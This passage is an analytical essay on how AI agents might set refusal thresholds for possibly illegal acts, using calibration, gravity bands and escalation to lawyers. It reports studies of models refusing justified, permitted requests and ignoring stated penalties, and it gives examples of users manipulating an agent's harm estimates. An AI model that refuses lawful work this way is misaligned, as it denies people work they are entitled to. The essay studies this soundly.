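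Developers can save labels when fitting the correction, but fewer when testing it. Fitting one function to all acts assumes that the model's errors are the same everywhere. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) avoids this assumption by fitting Platt scaling separately to clusters of similar cases. If there are few labels per jurisdiction, developers can compromise by sharing *a* across all jurisdictions and fitting only *b* separately. The same method would work for grave and mild acts, if the model counts gravity twice. But sharing *a* assumes that it is the same in every jurisdiction, which an average over all of them can't confirm. Guha and colleagues cite an X-ray model whose discrimination for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall but 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated, the ones who most needed a correct diagnosis.

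### When the law, the model or the requests change

If the model changes but the law doesn't, the labels remain valid. The developer can run the new model on the same acts and refit the correction for little more than the cost of running the model. But the developer may not notice the change. Between two rounds of Fezzi's study, only days apart, Google started serving a newer Gemini model under the old model's name. Discrimination on the same trials rose from 0.815 to 0.868, but a correction fitted to the old model might still have been wrong for the new one. Recording the version that answers each request and rerunning a small fixed set of acts every day would catch most such changes.

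A change in the law makes some labels wrong, so lawyers have to review those acts again. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend storing the sources as they stood on the date of each label. The old item can then stay as a question about the old date, alongside a new item for the new date. Such pairs also test whether the model's answers reflect the change.

Changes in what users ask for are harder to see. In Sudjianto and Burakov's data, the share of complaints that ended in a payment fell from 20.6% in 2015–2018 to 16.6% in 2025–2026. The correction fitted to 2024, when the rate was already about 17%, still gave an average forecast of 20% for the 2025–2026 complaints, presumably because the complaints had changed in ways that raised the model's scores. Detecting this kind of drift requires labelling a fresh random sample.

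Few developers will want to pay for all this alone, and their own results may not convince anyone else. Guha and colleagues give the example of a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters that invented material in 33% of an academic study's queries, while the company put the error rate at 10%. The questions may simply have differed, but the company hadn't published its own. Guha and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different budgets:

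- With a large budget, an independent body should test many systems every year on private data. Their model is the US standards agency NIST, which has evaluated facial recognition since 1994.
- With a medium budget, law firms, developers, academics and public bodies should form a consortium and divide the work.
- With a small budget, a funder should pay for narrow tests where they matter most, which the authors think is in tools for people who can't afford a lawyer.

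They had legal research and advice tools in mind, but a shared collection of labeled acts would also suit refusal thresholds well. Many developers could use the same 3,000 labels, as long as the acts stayed private. A developer working alone could follow the advice for small budgets and test one area of law in one jurisdiction properly, instead of spreading 300 labels over fifty.

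## When a graded threshold does worse than a simpler rule

A developer who can't get the hundreds or thousands of labeled acts that a low threshold requires could use a cruder rule that works with less accurate probabilities. Whether the cruder rule is a better choice depends mostly on the direction of the model's errors. A graded rule behaves like a cruder one when the model is overconfident, but it can do several times worse than the cruder rule when the model is underconfident.

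### The simpler rules

The crudest option is a fixed threshold, such as 50%. The developer then has to check the model's probabilities only around one value.

*Gravity bands* keep some of the grading. The developer sorts acts into two or three classes by how much harm they could do, and gives each class one threshold, such as 50%, 10% and 1%. Some acts then get a slightly wrong threshold. If the harm *H* is 30 times the benefit *B*, the exact threshold is 3.2%. Putting the act in the 10% band creates an expected loss of at most 2.1*B*, and the 1% band at most 0.7*B*.

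In return, the developer has only three cutoffs to test. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a decision rule depends only on which side of a cutoff a probability is on. So the developer can look for a good cutoff on the model's raw scores in each band instead of recalibrating the scores, but has to recheck the cutoffs when the mix of requests changes.

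A developer could also have the agent refuse only clearly illegal acts, or send uncertain cases to a lawyer. Sending cases to a lawyer requires a separate calculation, which comes after the comparison of the other rules.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

Military law has long required soldiers to refuse only clearly illegal orders. *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (Green, 1993) describes a customary principle that soldiers must disobey orders so manifestly illegal that they know, or ought to know, that the orders are unlawful. Under a similar test in the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who carried out an unlawful order escapes responsibility only if the law obliged the subordinate to obey, the subordinate didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

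Under the same article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015) connects this rule to the court's task of handling only the most serious violations. The rule resembles a gravity band, since the gravest crimes get the strictest treatment, but it doesn't require a soldier to refuse an order that has a 1% chance of involving such a crime.

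In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot with artificial intelligence should refuse orders from humans. The orders they consider include those that are manifestly unlawful, those that breach the laws of war less obviously, and those that merely appear unethical.

There is a good reason for agents to refuse more than manifestly illegal orders. The defense of superior orders mainly determines whether to punish someone who obeyed, and punishing a soldier for misjudging a doubtful order under pressure would be harsh. Advice on how to behave can be stricter, and the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) teaches that soldiers must refuse a command they believe is unlawful. An agent doesn't risk a court martial by refusing, and it can usually look up the law first.

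The arithmetic is also a reason not to use manifest illegality as the only test. Suppose an agent refuses only "clearly illegal" acts, meaning those with a probability of illegality above 95%. It would go ahead with a grave act that has *H* = 99*B* and a 70% probability of illegality, even though the expected loss is 69.3*B* from going ahead and 0.3*B* from refusing. The rule works better as an additional rule that forbids clearly illegal acts whatever their benefit, which is how O'Keefe used it in the three-branch procedure.

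### Ten thousand grave requests

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests with *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, so the threshold is 1%. The true probability of illegality is 0.2% for 9,900 ordinary requests and 5% for 100 suspicious ones. Doing an ordinary request has an expected loss of 0.198 and refusing it has one of 0.998. For a suspicious request the figures are 4.95 and 0.95. The agent should therefore do the ordinary ones and refuse the suspicious ones:

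- Correct decisions: 9,900 × 0.198 + 100 × 0.95 = 2,055
- Doing everything: 9,900 × 0.198 + 100 × 4.95 = 2,455
- Refusing everything: 9,900 × 0.998 + 100 × 0.95 = 9,975

The next table compares the rules for a calibrated model and for models that raise the true odds to the power *k*.

| Rule | Calibrated | Overconfident (*k* = 2) | Underconfident (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, or a band with a 1% threshold | 2,055 | 2,455 | 9,975 |
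| Fixed 10% | 2,455 | 2,455 | 2,055 |
| Fixed 50% | 2,455 | 2,455 | 2,455 |
| Refuse only above 95% | 2,455 | 2,455 | 2,455 |

The overconfident model gives the suspicious requests a probability of 0.28%, so the agent does all of them under the graded rule, as it would under the 50% rule. This kind of overconfidence can't make a graded rule worse than a 50% rule, because it moves every effective threshold towards 50% without crossing it. The 50% rule therefore also allows every grave act that the graded rule wrongly allows.

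The guarantee doesn't extend to other fixed thresholds. With *H* = 4*B* and *k* = 2, the graded threshold of 20% acts like 33%, while a fixed 10% threshold acts like 25%. If the true probability is 30%, the fixed rule correctly refuses and the graded rule doesn't. Similarly, the underconfident model in the table's second row makes every decision correctly because a 10% threshold happens to act like 1.2%.

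Underconfidence pushes low thresholds towards zero. The model with *k* = 0.5 gives the ordinary requests a probability of 4.3%, so under the graded rule the agent refuses all 10,000 requests. That prevents all 25 or so illegal acts, but also nearly 10,000 lawful ones. Refusing an ordinary request is the better choice only for someone who puts the harm of an illegal act above 499*B*.

The distortion doesn't have to be as large as in the table for the graded rule to make mistakes. The rule gets all 10,000 decisions right if *k* is between 0.74 and 1.56. Below 0.74 it refuses every request, and above 1.56 it complies with every request.

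In this stream, perfect probabilities reduce the loss by only 400 compared with the 50% rule, while underconfidence can increase it by 7,520. The reduction is small because about 20 of the 25 illegal acts are among the ordinary requests, which a graded threshold allows even with perfect probabilities. The true probabilities have a discrimination of only 0.60. For a developer who thinks the model is either calibrated or has a *k* below 0.74, the 50% rule has the lower expected loss if they give the second possibility more than about a 5% chance.

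That calculation assumes the developer can't find out before choosing whether the model is underconfident or overconfident. In practice, underconfidence is much easier to notice. An agent that refuses every request will draw complaints on its first day, while one that does five illegal acts it should have refused may draw none for years. A short trial on ordinary requests would probably reveal underconfidence, the more damaging error, and leave the developer to worry mainly about overconfidence, where grading is safe.

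### Poor ranking, directional bias and other mixes

Real models won't separate the two groups of requests so neatly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of illegality above 1% to 80 of the suspicious requests but also to 10% of the ordinary ones. Refusing the 80 saves 320, but needlessly refusing 990 ordinary requests loses 792. The total is 2,927, which is worse than under the 50% rule. If the model catches 80 suspicious requests, the graded rule beats the 50% rule only if the model wrongly flags at most about 4% of ordinary requests.

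Poor ranking alone can't cause this, however. It shrinks the benefit of grading towards zero, but only miscalibration makes the benefit negative. Of the 1,070 requests the model flagged, about six (0.56%) are illegal. A calibrated model would have given them a 0.56% probability of being illegal, and the agent would have done them all. As long as a model is calibrated for acts of each gravity, its graded rule can't do worse than any fixed threshold on the same probabilities, because it makes the best choice for each probability the model gives.

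A moderate bias in either direction does no damage in this stream, because the agent still separates 0.2% from 5% when the model's odds are three times too high or too low. If the odds are more than 5.2 times too low, the agent does everything, as under the 50% rule. If they are more than five times too high, it refuses everything and loses 9,975. A model that counts gravity twice could easily overstate the odds by that much for grave acts, which is another error that makes a graded rule worse than a crude one.

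The ranking of the rules also depends on how many requests are suspicious. Refusing everything becomes better than doing everything once the average probability is above 1%, which happens when more than one request in six is suspicious. With 2,000 suspicious requests out of 10,000, the losses are 3,484 for correct decisions, 9,884 for refusing everything and 11,484 for doing everything. An agent that often gets suspicious requests would therefore do better by being underconfident than by using a 50% rule.

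So far every request has been equally grave, and a fixed 1% threshold would have matched the graded rule exactly. To see what the grading adds, suppose the agent also receives 10,000 mild requests with *H* = *B* = 1, of which 9,000 have a 0.2% probability of illegality and 1,000 have 5%. The losses for all 20,000 requests are:

| Rule | Calibrated | Overconfident (*k* = 2) | Underconfident (*k* = 0.5) |
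|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, or bands of 50% and 1% | 2,123 | 2,523 | 10,043 |
| Fixed 50% | 2,523 | 2,523 | 2,523 |
| Fixed 1% | 3,023 | 2,523 | 19,907 |

The fixed 1% rule is never better than the others here, because it makes the agent refuse mild acts that are 95% likely to be lawful. The 2026 workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives another reason to avoid such a rule. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and automated enforcement could apply rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended. An agent that refuses at 1%, however serious or minor the possible offence, goes further than perfect enforcement because most of the acts it blocks are lawful.

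Two bands do exactly as well as the full graded rule in this example, which has only two levels of gravity. With more levels, bands would do slightly worse than a perfectly calibrated graded rule. Underconfidence harms both rules if the developer relies on the model's stated probabilities, but with bands the developer can avoid most of that harm by testing to pick each cutoff.

### Sending uncertain cases to a lawyer

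Statisticians call the option of declining to decide a *reject option*, and Chow worked out the best way to use it in 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a modern statement of Chow's rule, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from declining.

For an agent, let *C* be the cost of having a lawyer review a request, including the delay, and suppose the lawyer is always right. Comparing *C* with the expected losses from acting and refusing, *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*, shows that the agent should

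- do the act if *p* is below *C*/*H*,
- refuse if *p* is above 1 − *C*/*B*,
- escalate if *p* is in between.

The two limits have a gap between them only if *C* is less than *BH*/(*B* + *H*), which is 0.99 for the grave requests. With *C* = 0.5, the agent should escalate a grave request when its probability of illegality is between 0.5% and 50%. In the first stream, the agent would then send the 100 suspicious requests to a lawyer, which adds 50 to the total, instead of refusing them, which adds 95. The total falls from 2,055 to 2,010.

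The improvement is much larger if reviews are cheap. Once *C* is below 0.198, even the ordinary requests are worth reviewing. At *C* = 0.1, escalating all 10,000 requests gives a total loss of 1,000, less than half the smallest loss the agent could achieve alone. But half an hour with a lawyer who charges $500 an hour costs $250, so *C* = 0.1 would require each request to be worth $2,500 to the user and others, and few everyday requests are worth that much.

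*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes another of Chow's results, that declining more cases reduces errors with diminishing returns. The same is true in the stream, where a reviewer finds about one illegal act per 20 reviews among the 100 suspicious requests, but one per 500 among the ordinary ones.

Escalation doesn't remove the need for calibration, because the agent still uses its own probability to decide when to escalate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule does badly when the estimates contain significant errors. With *C* = 0.5 and *k* = 2, the lower limit of 0.5% acts like a limit of 6.7%. The agent then carries out all the suspicious requests without asking anyone, for the same total of 2,455 as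 before.

Underconfidence does less damage when lawyers are available. With *k* = 0.5, the agent escalates all 10,000 requests and loses 5,000, about half as much as if it had refused them all. That is still twice the loss of the 50% rule, and it holds only if the lawyers have time to read every request.

Lawyers also make mistakes. If a lawyer wrongly approves one illegal act in ten, the expected loss from reviewing a suspicious request rises by 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.495, to 0.995. Refusing loses 0.95, so the agent should refuse without a review. Escalation is most useful when the lawful version of a request is valuable, such as a hospital's request to share records with a research group, because refusing would lose far more than the lawyer's fee.

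### Arguments for rules that people can check

The expected losses leave out some advantages of simple rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares laws whose content legislators settle in advance, such as a speed limit, with laws whose content courts settle afterwards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. When people can find out at little expense how a law applies to them, their conduct is more likely to reflect what it requires.

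A graded threshold is close to a standard if the model estimates *H* separately for each request, because nobody knows in advance what the threshold will be. Gravity bands that list types of act, such as "searchable lists of home addresses", are closer to rules. Writing such a list takes work, but very little per request for an agent that handles thousands of similar requests a day. Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law is settled in advance from how complex it is. A developer could publish a long table of harms and the formula for the threshold. This would be a complicated rule, but still more predictable than a new estimate each time.

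Predictability helps the people an agent refuses. A user who learns that the agent won't publish home addresses without the residents' consent can show that the residents consented. A refusal is much harder to contest when the user learns only that the request scored 1.3% and the limit was 1%. The workshop participants considered ways of recording an agent's reasoning, partly because people need to understand a decision to contest it.

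Simple rules are also easier for outsiders to test. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, in some high-stakes settings such as government, people should have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. An inspector can check whether an agent refuses a list of forbidden acts by requesting each one in several ways. Checking that a 1% threshold works takes hundreds of labeled acts, and a model update could invalidate the result.

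The workshop report describes how an agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. Under a 1% threshold, this could happen if the user's sex moved the probability of illegality from 0.8% to 1.2%. An inspector would particularly want to catch this error, but an ordinary calibration test would miss such a small shift. A 50% rule would ignore a shift of that size unless the probability was already very close to 50%.

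Under a graded rule, a user who wants the home addresses could also try to manipulate two estimates. Saying that the residents agreed to publication lowers the probability of illegality, and saying that only ten colleagues will see the list lowers the harm. If the agent reduces *H* from 99*B* to 15*B*, the threshold rises from 1% to 6.25%, and the agent accepts a request with a 5% probability of illegality. If the developer has put all such lists in the gravest band, the claim about ten colleagues doesn't change the threshold.

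The fixed 50% rule deserves less credit for resisting manipulation, because it allows a request with a 5% chance of being illegal even without a reassuring story from the user. A fixed 1% rule refuses that request, but a false claim about consent can get past this rule as easily as a graded one. Protection comes from basing decisions on facts that the agent can verify, and a developer can do that under any of these rules.

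### Simple scores and hidden prices

Research on simple scoring rules gives some support for crude methods. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict how faculty would rate 111 psychology graduate students from their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. A formula with weights fitted to the data had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, while one that weighted the three factors equally had a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings, available for only 23 of the students, had a correlation of 0.19.

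Dawes explains that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the individual features they had recorded did. Fitted weights beat equal ones only when there are about 15 to 20 cases for each factor. Legal labels are expensive, so a developer may well have too few for fitted weights to do better.

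This suggests using a checklist instead of an overall probability. The agent would answer questions such as these: Are the listings personal data? Do the terms forbid copying? Are the pages behind a login? Each "yes" would add a point, and a developer could set a maximum score for each gravity band.

But Dawes's results are about ranking, and you can't tell from a good ranking whether two points means a 0.5% or a 3% chance of illegality. Adding points also works best when each factor pushes in the same direction whatever the others are, which is often not the case in law. If every resident consents, for example, the copying may be lawful however many points the request has. The checklist would therefore need exceptions, and enough of them would make it too complicated to count as a simple rule.

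Kaplow (2019), in *On the Design of Legal Rules*, argues against a different kind of simplification. In many areas of law, a plaintiff must first show some harm, the defendant must then show some benefit, and the court weighs the two only if both succeed. Kaplow finds that such step-by-step procedures lead to worse final decisions than weighing everything at once, because either side can lose at an early step even when the full balance of harm and benefit favors it. A refusal rule that considered gravity only when the probability of illegality was above 10% would have the same fault. It would ignore how much harm the 5% address request could do.

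Every refusal threshold implies a judgment about how much harm an illegal act does compared with a needless refusal, as the forum proposal's cap of 0.0001 did. Some developers may prefer a fixed threshold because it seems to spare them from weighing those harms, but it only applies the same ratio to every request. A fixed 50% threshold is right only if every illegal act does exactly as much harm as a needless refusal, whether the request involves bicycles or home addresses. A 10% threshold implies that every illegal act does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, and a 95% threshold implies that it does one nineteenth as much.

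The threshold makes the agent treat grave and mild acts as equally harmful, even if the developer chose it only out of a reasonable distrust of the model's small probabilities. Gravity bands let others see and dispute how heavily each level of harm is weighted, and they require far fewer judgments than a full scale of harms. For most developers today, bands with tested cutoffs are probably the best of these options, combined with a flat ban on clearly illegal acts and escalation where a request is valuable enough to justify it.

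### Whether models act on the probability they state

All of this assumes that the agent follows the rule, and models often don't when the rule is only an instruction. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models either answer a question or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, as specified in the prompt. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 99 requires 99% confidence. This rule is the graded threshold with λ as the ratio of harm to benefit.

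The models kept answering nearly every question when the penalty was raised, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the formula themselves to each model's stated confidence. The table gives average scores on this exam for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty.

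| Model | Model decides | Formula applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

All ten models did better when the formula made the decision, which is a strong argument for putting the threshold in ordinary program code outside the model. Yet every score in the table is still negative. The models overstated their confidence so much that even a correctly applied graded rule did worse than the simplest rule, declining every question, which would have scored zero.

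The test used 2025 models, many of them small, on exam questions, so newer agents may respond better to penalties. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding that GPT-4o was less likely to decline when its confidence was higher, because a model can base its decision on confidence but apply the same threshold whatever the penalty.

That built-in threshold seems to vary a lot between models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models factual questions, then measured how often they declined when given the option. Gemma 3 27B declined 68% of the time and Gemma 4 31B declined 15%, though their accuracy was similar (54% and 58%). Declining was only loosely related to being wrong. GPT-4o declined 85% of the questions it had answered incorrectly, but also 65% of those it had answered correctly.

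Models can also refuse when their own reasoning gives them grounds to help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around rules. In most of them, the user had an obvious good reason to break the rule. For example, some rules came from a body with no authority or took effect retroactively, and others were fair but the user's situation justified an exception. The rest, included for comparison, were requests to evade fair rules without such a reason. Across 18 configurations, models declined 75% of the justified requests, and 60% even when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

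In 57% of the responses to justified requests, and in more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning has little influence on whether they refuse. The 57% is probably too high, because GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. A model could also discuss the case for breaking a rule and decide that the user should still follow it.

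The models differed more in how permissive they were than in how well they judged. GPT-5.4 helped with about 8% to 11% of justified requests, depending on the version. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with 34% of the comparison requests. The rules included those of landlords, schools and clubs as well as laws, and the researchers didn't ask the models for a probability of illegality. So the study doesn't show that a model would put that probability at 0.2% and then refuse, but its results suggest that this is quite likely.

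In the stream of 10,000 grave requests, if a model refused 5% of the ordinary requests whatever probability it stated, the extra loss would be 396, which would cancel almost all of the 400 that perfect probabilities save. Program code outside the model can block an act whose stated probability is too high, but it can't correct these refusals, because when the model declines an act with a probability of 0.2%, there is no act for the code to allow. A developer has to count how often the model refuses requests that the rule permits, and reduce those refusals by changing the prompt, the training or the model.
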